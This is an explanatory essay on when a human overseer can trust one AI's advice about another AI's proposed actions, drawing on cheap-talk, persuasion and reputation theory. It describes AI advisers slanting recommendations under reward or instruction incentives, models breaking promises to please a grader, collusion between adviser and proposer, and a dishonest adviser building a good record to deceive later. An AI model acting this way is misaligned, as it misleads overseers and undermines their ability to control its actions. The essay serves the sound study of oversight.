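# Whether a human overseer can trust one AI system's advice about another AI's proposals

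## An overseer, an AI that proposes and an AI that advises

People who use AI systems increasingly have to approve or reject actions that they cannot fully evaluate, and some of them ask a second AI system for advice. The *overseer* is the human who must approve or reject a proposed action. The *proposer* is the AI system that proposes the action, for instance a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software with little supervision. The *adviser* is a second AI system that tells the overseer what it knows about the proposal. The advice is useful because the adviser has the time and skill to examine the proposal and the overseer does not. It is hard to trust for the same reason, since an overseer who cannot judge the proposal may be equally unable to judge the advice. The central question is when an adviser's claims give the overseer information about the proposal and when they only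 move the overseer towards a decision.

### Why overseers need advice

Often the overseer lacks time more than understanding. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, an online essay, argues that a person could understand almost any single action by an early powerful AI, given enough time to investigate it. But such a system takes many actions, so its overseers have to limit the human labour spent on each one, and in practice they can't understand any action that would require more. A discussion under the essay gives the example of a code change. To review it properly, a person needs to understand the relevant parts of the code base, the tests that the AI added and the purpose of the change.

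Software companies already face this shortage. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling merged code changes per engineer with AI. After ten months, the company had nearly reached that goal. The load on each reviewer doubled, automated reviews soon covered more changes than human reviews did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat, so the study found no sign by those measures that quality had suffered.

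Overseers also become less attentive as they review more requests. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its requests to run a command. Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request partway through a session. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for its own product, but neither fact easily explains the decline within sessions.

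The proposer's own explanation is a poor substitute for advice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour. Human approval also doesn't prove that anyone understood the proposal. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) observes that a person who understands nothing about an agent's output can still satisfy a rule that requires only approval or rejection.

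The question goes back to 2016, when the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote about the "informed oversight problem" of how to train a system so that its overseer can accurately assess what it does. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) took up the problem in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They credit Christiano with observing that an overseer cleverer than the system may still fail, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. For example, a fairly simple program could plagiarise a novel and reword it so that a much cleverer reader would not find the original. Christiano suggested training the system to produce a report alongside each action, such as a list of the works a story draws on. Taylor and colleagues thought it unclear what such a report should contain when nobody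 has foreseen the offence. They also distinguished the problem from "scalable oversight", which other researchers then used to mean the problem of training systems when human feedback is hard to obtain. Informed oversight concerns systems that are complex and possibly deceptive, even where feedback is easy to obtain. A commenter on *Informed oversight*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital, noted that if one system is rewarded for both acting and reporting, training will favour actions that give it a lot to report. Having a separate adviser write the report avoids that distortion, but somebody must then decide what to reward the adviser for.

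### A database change

Suppose a coding agent proposes a script that merges duplicate customer records in a company's live database and deletes the leftover rows. A mistake would be serious. Anthropic grades harm by its coding agent on a ten-point scale, and deleting rows from a live database rates a 7. For illustration, assume the overseer knows from experience that 70% of such changes are safe. Approving a safe change is worth +1, approving a flawed one is worth −3, and rejecting either is worth 0.

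If *p* is the overseer's probability that the change is safe, the expected value of approving is

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 3 = 4*p* − 3.

The expected value of approving reaches zero at *p* = 0.75, so the overseer should approve only at 75% confidence or more. At 70% confidence, approving has an expected value of −0.2. Without advice, the overseer therefore rejects and gets 0, although most of the changes they reject are safe. With perfect advice, they would approve every safe change and reject every flawed one, for an expected value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, which is the most that any advice about this proposal can be worth.

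Advice can be far from perfect and still help. The odds that the change is safe start at 7 to 3 and must reach 3 to 1 to justify approval. By Bayes' rule, a recommendation to approve raises the odds enough only if the adviser is at least 9/7 times (about 1.3 times) as likely to give it for a safe change as for a flawed one. An adviser that recommends every safe change must therefore not recommend at least two in nine flawed ones. If it doesn't recommend half of the flawed ones, the overseer's confidence after a recommendation rises to 0.7/0.85, or about 82%, and the advice is worth 0.7 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.25 per proposal.

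All of this assumes the overseer knows how often the adviser recommends flawed changes. That frequency depends partly on the adviser's skill and partly on its incentives.

### Where an AI's incentives come from

To understand a human adviser's incentives, an overseer can ask about fees, employers and reputation. An AI adviser's incentives come instead from its training reward, its instructions and the dispositions it has learned.

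In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever tendencies led to high scores. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. If developers scored an adviser by how often overseers accepted its recommendations, training would push it to make recommendations that overseers accept, whether or not they are sound. The trained model may only have picked up habits that happened to score well, without pursuing a high score as its goal.

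A model that tracks the grader's judgement is hard to distinguish from one that does what its developers intend, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership of OpenAI, the model's developer, preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during its training, before any safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had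 learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The public did not use these versions, but the comparison is good evidence that beliefs about reward can drive what a model does, and that further training can strengthen the effect.

Instructions can create an incentive that nobody intended. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models how much a fictional company should cut from an investment. Every prompt told the model to be objective, and two sentences stated whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached a target. When the forecast fell just short of the target, models reporting to the chief executive increased their recommended cuts by 8.1 percentage points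 of the budget, and models reporting to the auditor by 4.3 points. The 3.8-point difference is modest and statistically borderline (p = 0.065), but a follow-up with four of the models strengthens the evidence. All four reported to the chief executive, and their recommended cuts grew by 12.2 points when the bonus went to the chief executive but by only 4.2 when it went to a colleague. Three of the eight models, all of them older than the leading systems of late 2026, showed no significant tendency to cut more for the chief executive's bonus.

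Developers also train models towards a stable character, often one set out in a written constitution, but an honest character protects an adviser from bad incentives only up to a point. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught a small open model a constitution that included a rule against helping anyone cause serious harm. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests framed as maths problems. Halfway through this second training, the model gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the same model without the constitution. By the end, the two rates were about equal. In 92% of the constitution-trained model's harmful answers, its reasoning included an argument that its rules did not cover the case, compared with 34% for the other model. Some of the character survived a separate course of training that rewarded cheating on coding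 tasks. Afterwards, the constitution-trained models still cheated less than the original on written tasks unlike those in the training.

Treating a model as if it had a payoff means predicting that, in a given setting, its messages will shift in whatever direction raises some quantity, such as its score or its supervisor's bonus. The adviser's *bias* is the gap between the decision that would raise that quantity most and the decision that is best for the overseer. This prediction does not assume that the model has feelings or means to deceive. So and Imas, for instance, define their effect by the models' output and make no claim about intent. The prediction also does not assume that a model has the same goal in every setting. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of tasks, since a model may think about graders when it writes code but not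 when it chats.

The approach assumes that the model responds to its payoff consistently and skilfully enough for the theory to apply. But a model may stay honest out of habit when lying would increase its payoff, or slant its advice when it has nothing to gain. Experiments therefore need to test whether real models behave like the advisers in economic theory.

### Credible and persuasive claims

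A claim is *credible* if the overseer has good reason to believe it, either because of the adviser's incentives or because the overseer can check it. A claim is *persuasive* if it changes the overseer's belief, whether or not it is true.

The adviser might send a fluent page of analysis concluding that the database change is safe. If it would have sent an equally fluent page calling a flawed change safe, the page is no evidence of safety, so the probability that the change is safe stays at 70% and the overseer should still reject it. An overseer who finds such pages convincing will approve everything and average −0.2 per proposal, which is worse than they would have done without an adviser.

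Now suppose the adviser names two records, says they belong to different customers, and says the script would merge them. The overseer can look up both rows in a minute and read the one line of the script that matches them. This is *checkable evidence*, a claim the overseer can confirm or refute with an amount of effort they can manage, and its value doesn't depend on the adviser's motives. A bare statement that the change is safe can be credible too, but only if the overseer has reason to think the adviser gains nothing when a flawed change goes through. Such a reason is hard to find when two sentences in a prompt can bias a recommendation.

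In an exchange that So and Imas reproduce, a model reasoned that cancelling a research programme would lift income past the bonus threshold, and added that the bonus should not be the main driver of the decision. It then recommended cancellation to the chief executive, citing the lead chemist's departure and pressure on margins but not mentioning the bonus. The exchange does not show why the recommendation differs from the reasoning, and the stated reasons may be sound. But a board member who saw only the recommendation would have had no cue to discount it.

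### Single advisers, critics, consultancy and debate

The simplest arrangement is a single adviser that recommends approval or rejection and gives its reasons. If the overseer cannot check any of those reasons, the adviser's messages are what economists call *cheap talk*: they are unverifiable, they bind nobody, and the adviser gives up nothing by sending them. The amount of information they can convey depends on the adviser's bias.

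A *critic* is an adviser whose task is to find and report flaws. The case for critics rests on an asymmetry described by the commenter on Arbital. Some good work has a short proof that it is good. For example, an agent that fills in part of a Sudoku grid can show that its entries are right by filling in the rest. For other work, the only short proof available is that it is bad. Anyone who can decode a message hidden in a picture can prove it is there by revealing it, but no comparably short proof shows that a picture contains no message. The database change is more like the picture, because one wrongly merged pair of customers proves that the script is flawed, while any number of correctly merged pairs leaves the rest of the table in doubt. A critic looks for this kind of decisive evidence. If it reports no flaw, that is reassuring only if it would have found and reported one, so the overseer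 must still rely on the critic's skill and incentives.

Researchers have also built experimental formats in which a *judge*, either a human or a weaker AI model standing in for one, gives the verdict. In *consultancy*, one AI argues for one answer before the judge. In *debate*, two AIs with opposed goals argue before the judge, so one might defend the database change while the other attacks it. Researchers hope that each will expose the other's errors, and a body of computational theory addresses which questions a judge of limited ability could settle this way.

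A second AI is of little use to the overseer if it sides with the first. *Collusion* occurs when an adviser covers for a proposer to the overseer's detriment, and it does not require the two to communicate. In practice, the two roles are often poorly separated. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. Of those who answered, 47% said that their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code that those agents wrote. Such an adviser may repeat the proposer's mistakes without colluding, and an overseer who sees only that the two agree cannot tell shared mistakes from collusion.

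## What a single adviser with its own interests can convey

An adviser whose claims nobody can check may still convey some information if its interests are close enough to the overseer's. In Crawford and Sobel's model (*Strategic Information Transmission*, 1982), a sender observes the state of the world and sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The sender reports only a range in which the state lies, and its reports become less precise as the two parties' interests diverge.

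### Advice about a decision on a scale

The model is easiest to follow when the decision is a matter of degree. Suppose the overseer of the database change has to choose what share of the duplicate records the script may merge before a person inspects the results. The best share, *ω*, depends on the state of the data and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Only the adviser knows *ω*. The overseer's payoff from choosing a share *a* is −(*a* − *ω*)², which falls as the error grows in either direction. The adviser's payoff is −(*a* − *ω* − *b*)², which is highest when the share is *b* above the overseer's best share. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) sets out this version of the model to test language models.

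The overseer cannot rely on exact reports in this setting. If the overseer took reports at face value, an adviser with a bias of 0.12 that knew the best share to be 0.40 would report 0.52. If the overseer expected this and subtracted 0.12 from every report, the adviser would do better to report 0.64. Whatever amount the overseer subtracts, the adviser gains by inflating its report by that amount plus 0.12, so the two never settle on a correction.

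An adviser with its own interests can still report honestly if its reports are vague. Suppose it says only "low" or "high", and the overseer responds to each word by choosing the midpoint of the range it stands for. An adviser that wants a slightly higher share can get one only by saying "high" when the truth is "low", which raises the share by a large step. If that step overshoots so far that the adviser would prefer the lower share, it has no reason to lie.

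The point that divides two neighbouring ranges, or *cells*, must therefore lie exactly where the adviser doesn't mind which message it sends. Let one cell run from *t*₀ to *t*₁ and the next from *t*₁ to *t*₂. The overseer responds with the midpoints (*t*₀ + *t*₁)/2 and (*t*₁ + *t*₂)/2. When the best share is *t*₁, the adviser wants *t*₁ + *b*, and it is indifferent only if that value is halfway between the two responses:

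*t*₁ + *b* = ½ [(*t*₀ + *t*₁)/2 + (*t*₁ + *t*₂)/2].

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

*t*₂ − *t*₁ = (*t*₁ − *t*₀) + 4*b*.

Each cell is 4*b* longer than the one below it, so an adviser that wants high shares can be fairly precise when it recommends a low share, but its high recommendations have to be vague.

This rule also limits the number of cells. If there are *N* cells and the shortest has length *ℓ*, their lengths add up to *Nℓ* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1), which must equal 1. Since *ℓ* must be positive, *N* cells fit only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. Two cells need a bias below 1/4, and three need one below 1/12. The largest possible number of cells is −½ + ½√(1 + 2/*b*), rounded up to a whole number.

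With a bias of 0.12, the maximum is two intervals. The shorter one has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26, so the adviser reports whether the best share lies in [0, 0.26] or in [0.26, 1], and the overseer responds with 0.13 or 0.63. At the boundary, the adviser's ideal is 0.26 + 0.12 = 0.38, which is halfway between the two responses. The overseer's expected loss, the average squared error, is (0.26³ + 0.74³)/12, or about 0.035. With no advice, the overseer would choose 0.5, for an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. The advice therefore reduces the overseer's typical error, the square root of the expected loss, from about 29 percentage points to 19.

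The vagueness also hurts the adviser, whose expected loss is the overseer's loss plus *b*², or about 0.050. If the adviser could commit to reporting *ω* exactly, its loss would fall to 0.014 and the overseer's to zero. Both would prefer that, but the adviser can't make a binding commitment in cheap talk.

A small bias also doesn't guarantee that the parties communicate. If the overseer ignores every message, the adviser has no reason to make its messages depend on the truth, and if they don't depend on the truth, the overseer is right to ignore them. Economists call this outcome *babbling*. It is possible at any level of bias, and in this example it is the only possible outcome once the bias reaches 1/4. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in Crawford and Sobel's proof that these partitions exist, but replaced it with a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

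### Letting the adviser decide

In this model, an overseer who trusts the adviser's knowledge but not its motives usually does better by letting the adviser decide than by taking its advice and keeping the decision. An adviser that chose the share itself would always choose *ω* + *b*, and the overseer would lose exactly *b*². At a bias of 0.12, the loss is 0.014, less than half of what the overseer loses by taking advice.

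| Bias | Most cells possible | Overseer's loss with the best possible advice | Overseer's loss if the adviser decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0263 | 0.0064 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 | 0.0144 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

The relative gap is widest for small biases, where the loss from vague communication is close to *b*/3 and the loss from handing over the decision is *b*². At a bias of 0.01, the first loss is about 33 times the second. The overseer does better by keeping the decision only when the bias exceeds about 0.29, and the adviser's messages convey nothing at that level of bias.

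*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that a principal prefers to delegate to a better-informed agent as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. It also found that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. An overseer who approves or rejects an AI's proposals holds such a veto, but this result does not always count against human approval. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* (Marino, 2007) showed that it depends on what the agent would propose. If the prospect of a veto discourages the agent from proposing poor projects that it would otherwise have carried out, and such projects are likely enough, the veto is better than delegation at any feasible level of conflict.

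A more basic problem is that these results assume the principal knows the agent's bias. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) consider this unrealistic for AI systems. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, they ask when a person should delegate to an agent whose values and beliefs are both uncertain. Their answer depends on how much the person delegates. To be willing to delegate every possible decision, the person must come to share the agent's preferences between actions on learning what it believes and values. Even if the two are known to have the same values, the person needs what they call total trust, which means that whenever the person learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, the person must expect the same.

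Delegating one type of decision requires much less. Suppose a person thinks rain is 50% likely and will be offered a bet on it at unknown odds. They know the agent will say either 60% or 40%, and they are sure that it will rain if the agent says 60% and stay dry if it says 40%. The agent is badly underconfident and will turn down some bets that the person would want to take, but delegating never lowers the person's expected payoff. If the bet pays 0.5 for rain and costs 0.5 otherwise, its expected value is zero if the person decides alone and 0.25 if the agent decides, because the agent accepts only when it will rain. Herrmann and colleagues add a complication that the older theory lacks. A more capable AI also faces different decisions, some riskier than any a person would have encountered, so its choices on familiar problems are an incomplete guide.

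### Recommending approval or rejection

The overseer of the database change usually has two options, so the adviser's only useful messages are "approve" and "reject". An overseer who follows every recommendation has in effect handed the decision to the adviser, and is left to decide only whether the recommendations are worth following.

A moderate bias does limited harm here, but a larger one can make the advice worthless. Suppose the adviser examines the script and its resulting confidence that the script is safe is equally likely to be anything from 40% to 100%, with an average of 70%, as before. The overseer, who counts a flawed approval as −3, would like a recommendation to approve whenever that confidence is at least 75%. An adviser with the same priorities would be worth 0.21 per proposal. An adviser that counts a flawed approval as only −2 recommends approval from 67% confidence upwards.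 The changes it recommends are safe 83% of the time, so the overseer should follow its advice, which is still worth 0.19. If the adviser counts a flawed approval as −1, it recommends approval from 50% upwards. Its recommended changes are then safe exactly 75% of the time, and its advice is worth nothing. If the adviser cares even less about flaws, a sensible overseer rejects everything it recommends.

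The extreme case is an adviser that wants the change approved whatever the script does. It would send its most convincing message whether the change was safe or flawed, so its advice conveys nothing, like the fluent page of analysis described earlier, and the overseer should reject the change.

### Committing to a reporting rule

The same adviser could do far better for itself if it could commit to a reporting rule before seeing the script. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, analysed this situation using the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and wants to reach the right verdict, while the prosecutor wants convictions. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must by law report all the findings.

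The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent, so an investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to conviction 30% of the time. The investigation that best serves the prosecutor points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. When it points to guilt, the judge is exactly 50% sure that the defendant is guilty, which is just enough to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that the prosecutor designed the investigation to secure convictions. The judge is right 70% of the time, no more often than if they had acquitted everyone without listening.

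The database adviser's best rule has the same form. It calls every safe change safe, and it calls flawed changes safe as often as it can without pushing the overseer's confidence below 75%, which is seven times in nine, or 78%. The overseer then approves 0.7 + 0.3 × 7/9, or 93%, of proposals. The overseer's expected value is 0.7 − 3 × 0.233, which is zero, the same as for rejecting everything. The recommendations do contain information, since every change the adviser calls flawed is flawed, but to win approvals the adviser calls so many flawed changes safe that the overseer gains nothing from it.

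Whether an AI adviser can commit in this way is debatable. Hasani Balyani and colleagues argue that it can't, because a language model sends its message after seeing the case and cannot bind itself to a reporting policy that outsiders have verified. That is true of a single conversation, but a developer who deploys an unchanging model has fixed how it will respond to each kind of case, and overseers can learn how often it passes flawed changes by comparing its recommendations with later outcomes. If the developer tuned the model to maximise approvals by overseers who track that record, the tuning would lead to the 78% rule. An overseer could then correctly find that the adviser's recommendations were right 75% of the time and still gain nothing from its advice.

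*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies the cases in between, where a sender announces a reporting rule but may interfere with the report. In its example, a country's leader wants a firm to invest and asks the central bank for a report on the economy, which is equally likely to be good or bad. If the bank is fully independent, the leader commissions a blurred report, and the firm expects a profit of 1/4, the same as with no report. If the leader can dictate the report one time in three, the firm would not trust good news from a blurred report enough to invest heavily. The leader therefore commissions a fully revealing one, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. If interference is any more likely than that, the firm will not make a large investment even after good news from a fully revealing report, and the leader's influence falls sharply.

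In the database example, the adviser's side can keep approvals at 93% by making the official reports stricter to compensate for interference, as long as the adviser follows its official rule at least two times in nine. At exactly that rate, the rule must reveal every flaw. If interference is any more frequent, the overseer should reject everything. The overseer's payoff is zero throughout, so the firm's benefit from a weaker institution does not extend to every decision.

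### An adviser that may or may not be honest

Overseers of AI systems seldom know an adviser's interests, and some advisers may have none that conflict with theirs. Suppose the adviser is honest with probability *h* and otherwise calls every change safe. The overseer should always believe a warning, since only the honest adviser gives one. A recommendation to approve is ambiguous. It comes with every safe change and with a share 1 − *h* of the flawed ones, so following it is worth

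0.7 − 0.3 × (1 − *h*) × 3 = 0.7 − 0.9(1 − *h*).

This is positive when *h* is above 2/9, or about 22%, which is also the share of flawed changes that an adviser must decline to recommend for its advice to be useful. When *h* is 90%, the advice is worth 0.61 per proposal. Even a rather untrustworthy adviser is worth following in this example, because most changes are safe and the overseer needs only a little evidence to approve them.

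The threshold depends on the stakes and on what the dishonest adviser wants. If a flawed change caused a loss of 30 instead of 3, the overseer would need to be more than 92% sure that the adviser was honest. If the dishonest adviser wanted to harm the overseer, it would call flawed changes safe and safe changes flawed. At the original stakes, following the advice would then be worth 0.7*h* − 0.9(1 − *h*), which is positive only when *h* exceeds 56%.

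The probability *h* also means something different for an AI than for a human profession. A company that consults many human advisers, 80% of them honest, gets mostly honest advice. If it consults one AI model thousands of times and is 80% confident that the model is honest, the advice may be honest every time or dishonest every time. The expected value per proposal is the same in both cases, but a company that is wrong about the model risks losses on every proposal.

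### What a good record proves

Watching how an adviser's advice turns out is the natural way to learn whether it is honest. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are unclear. People become credible by repeatedly supplying accurate and valuable information, which can sustain a long relationship without a binding contract. But in some situations, they benefit from exploiting the good reputation they have built.

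A dishonest adviser may tell the truth about a small proposal so that it can lie about a larger one later. Suppose the overseer will receive an ordinary database change now and a company-wide migration later, with gains and losses ten times as large. Each is 70% likely to be safe. The adviser gains 1 if the overseer approves a flawed ordinary change and 10 if they approve a flawed migration. Now suppose the ordinary change is flawed. If the adviser calls it safe, it gains 1, but the failure exposes it and the overseer ignores its advice on the migration. If it warns the overseer, it gains nothing now but keeps their trust. There is then a 30% chance that the migration is flawed and the adviser can pass it off as safe, which is worth 3 on average, more than the 1 it would gain by lying now.

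The overseer learns nothing about the adviser's honesty from the accurate warning, because an honest adviser and a dishonest one would both have given it. If the overseer thought the adviser was 60% likely to be honest before, they should still think so afterwards. A thousand accurate reports on minor changes would be no better if a dishonest adviser waiting to lie about the migration would have made the same reports. The record would be informative if it included cases where a dishonest adviser had as much to gain from lying as it ever would.

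*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes Bénabou and Laroque's (1992) version of Sobel's model, in which even honest advisers are sometimes wrong. In that setting, an overseer couldn't conclude from one bad recommendation that an adviser is dishonest. A dishonest adviser sometimes tells the truth to build its reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

Morris himself examines whether an honest adviser would tell the truth, as these earlier models assumed. In his model, a decision maker suspects that an adviser may be biased towards one option. In the last round of advice, an honest adviser reports what it has seen and a biased one always recommends its favoured option. If the adviser has a 50% chance of being honest and its information is right 90% of the time, a report against the favoured option lowers the decision maker's belief in that option from 50% to 10%, while a report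 in favour raises it only to 63%. An adviser with a better reputation has more influence, so in earlier rounds even an honest adviser wants to look unbiased. Recommending the favoured option damages its reputation, even when the recommendation later proves correct, because biased advisers recommend that option more often.

An honest adviser that cares about its future influence might call some safe database changes flawed, to avoid resembling an adviser that approves everything. If it cares enough about the future, its advice conveys no information. Concern for reputation still has benefits in this model, since it makes biased advisers behave better and helps the decision maker identify them. Whether these benefits outweigh the lost information depends on the model's parameters. Neither frequent warnings nor accurate small recommendations prove to an overseer that an adviser is honest.

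Unlike in the reputation models, an overseer can give an AI the same proposal many times, with no memory of earlier tests, and can plant known flaws. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes a model by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which a principal tests an AI without revealing which tasks are real. If the AI has imperfect recall and the principal can run enough tests, a misaligned AI either eventually misbehaves in a test or behaves well to avoid detection, and the principal does as well as if the AI were aligned. This result requires that the AI can't tell the tests from the real tasks. An AI that could recognise the migration as real would be in the same position as Sobel's adviser.

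### Limiting how many cases an AI can influence

Fudenberg and Liang's own model describes an overseer who can't tell an aligned AI from a misaligned one and must decide how much to let either of them do. In their example, a hospital knows that 40% of patients need a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth +1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. Without more information, the hospital treats nobody and gets 0. It then gives an AI a new attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how the attribute relates to the need for treatment.

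In the best case, the smaller group consists of exactly the patients who need treatment, and the AI reports this. The hospital treats them and gets 0.4. In the worst case, the attribute is just as informative, but the AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the hospital's records. The hospital treats the larger group, none of whom need it, and gets −0.6. Checking the AI's claims against known totals therefore doesn't catch a report that leads the hospital to make the wrong decision for every patient.

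The hospital can control which attributes the AI uses. Suppose it offers one that isolates only 10% of patients. An aligned AI can then steer treatment to at most 10% who need it, and a misaligned one to at most 10% who don't. The misaligned AI can't get the other 90% treated, because it would have to claim that at least half of them needed treatment, which is 45% of all patients and more than the 40% in the records. This protection holds until the isolated group reaches 20%, when half of the remaining patients is exactly 40% of the total.

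Fudenberg and Liang plot the best and worst outcomes against each other and keep only the pairs that no other choice of attributes improves on. This frontier has three corners in the 40% example. At the "distrust point", the AI gets no useful attribute and the hospital gets 0 in both the best and worst cases. At the "hedge point", just under 20% of patients are open to the AI's influence, and the outcomes are close to +0.2 and −0.2. The "trust point" is the full split, with outcomes of +0.4 and −0.6. Each extra unit of possible gain adds one unit of possible loss between distrust and hedging, and two units between hedging and trust.

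If the hospital treats the weight on the worst case as the probability that the AI is misaligned, it should trust the AI fully when that probability is below one-third, hedge between one-third and one-half, and distrust the AI above one-half. Hedging is worthwhile only when the need for treatment is fairly evenly balanced. If fewer than a third or more than two-thirds of patients in every group need treatment, the hedge point disappears, and a hospital that maximises its expected payoff should switch directly from trust to distrust at one-half.

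The size of the best hedge also depends on how evenly patients are split between those who need treatment and those who don't. The best hedge leaves 30% of patients open to the AI's influence when 65% need treatment, but only 4% when 52% do. In an extension, the hospital can also limit how informative an attribute might be. When at most a third of patients need treatment and the hospital gives intermediate weight to the worst case, it should use attributes that can sometimes prove a patient needs treatment but can never prove a patient doesn't.

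The database overseer can also cap the adviser's influence. Suppose they let the adviser's recommendations decide only ten changes in every thousand and reject the rest. They can then gain at most 10 and lose at most 30. The cap's main advantage over relying on reputation is that it works without any knowledge of the adviser's motives. But a tighter cap reduces the possible gain along with the possible loss, and the overseers who most need advice have too many proposals to reject nearly all of them.

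Fudenberg and Liang acknowledge that, in their model, the AI is either completely aligned with the designer or completely opposed, the designer decides only once, and the relationship between attributes and need is as favourable or as unfavourable as possible. The hospital also has a reliable record of how many patients need treatment. An overseer has such a record for routine database changes, but may not have one for a kind of proposal no company has tried before.

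### How well the assumptions fit AI advisers

The assumption of a known and stable bias fits AI advisers worst. In So and Imas's experiment, two sentences about who a model reported to shifted its recommendations, so a model's bias can change between deployments. An overseer who doesn't know the size or direction of the bias can't work out which ranges the adviser's words stand for. Theoretical models in which the adviser's type is uncertain are closer to the real situation, but most allow only an honest or a dishonest adviser, whereas a real AI adviser might be honest about security flaws and biased about costs.

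Advisers in economic models also know the truth and pursue their interests without error. An AI adviser may misunderstand the script, and its mistakes reduce the value of its advice whatever its motives. It may also be less calculating than the theory requires. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) adds a cost of lying to Crawford and Sobel's model. This cost could represent the risk of an audit or an aversion to lying, and it can make more informative communication possible. Training that makes a model reluctant to state falsehoods might have the same effect, and in tests of the Crawford–Sobel game, language models have revealed much more than the theory allows. The overseer can rely on this reluctance only if it persists when the adviser would gain most from lying.

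The theory's receiver is also idealised. They know how the sender's messages depend on the truth, apply Bayes' rule correctly and ignore empty claims without effort, so a babbling adviser, whose messages carry no information, leaves them no worse off than having no adviser. The users who approve 97% of a coding agent's requests do not resemble this receiver. Advice that the theory values at zero could therefore leave an overseer worse off than no advice if they are not disciplined enough to reject proposals.

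The easiest assumption for an overseer to change is that they cannot verify anything the adviser tells them. Kartik traces a separate line of theory to Grossman and Milgrom, who in 1981 studied senders that can withhold information but cannot lie about it. An adviser that points to two customer records and the line of code that would merge them is closer to that kind of sender, because the overseer can check both the records and the code.

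## Checkable evidence and advisers with opposed interests

Even an adviser that wants every change approved can be useful if it holds evidence that it can show or hide but cannot falsify. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied this case using a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and wants to sell as much as possible. He may conceal data or report it vaguely, but his reports must be true, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or because the law forbids false advertising. In equilibrium, he conceals nothing that matters to the buyer's decision. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument in a 1980 working paper, and Grossman published an article on warranties and disclosure in 1981.

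### Why silence can be bad news

Suppose, as before, that the adviser's confidence in the script is equally likely to be anything from 40% to 100%. It now has a test log that proves its figure, and it wants the overseer to be as confident as possible. If the overseer treated silence as the average case, 70%, any adviser with a higher figure would show its log. Only advisers with figures between 40% and 70% would then stay silent, and their average is 55%. Once the overseer lowers their estimate to 55%, any adviser with a figure above 55% gains by showing its log too, and the average for silent advisers falls to 47.5%. This process, which economists call *unravelling*, ends only when the overseer treats silence as the worst case, 40%. Milgrom calls this attitude "extreme skepticism".

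In Milgrom's proof, the salesman can always report his data in full, so he will choose a different report only if it leaves the buyer at least as optimistic. A buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, and a buyer who is right on average and never too pessimistic can never be too optimistic either. Every report therefore leads to the same estimate as full disclosure.

The overseer of the database change can use a simpler rule and reject the change unless the log shows at least 75%. The adviser then discloses every log that passes, and its advice is worth 0.21 per proposal, the same as advice from an adviser that shares the overseer's priorities.

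### When the overseer does not know what evidence exists

Milgrom's result depends on the strong assumption that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". An overseer usually can't verify this about an AI adviser, which may have run no tests, or run them and withheld the results.

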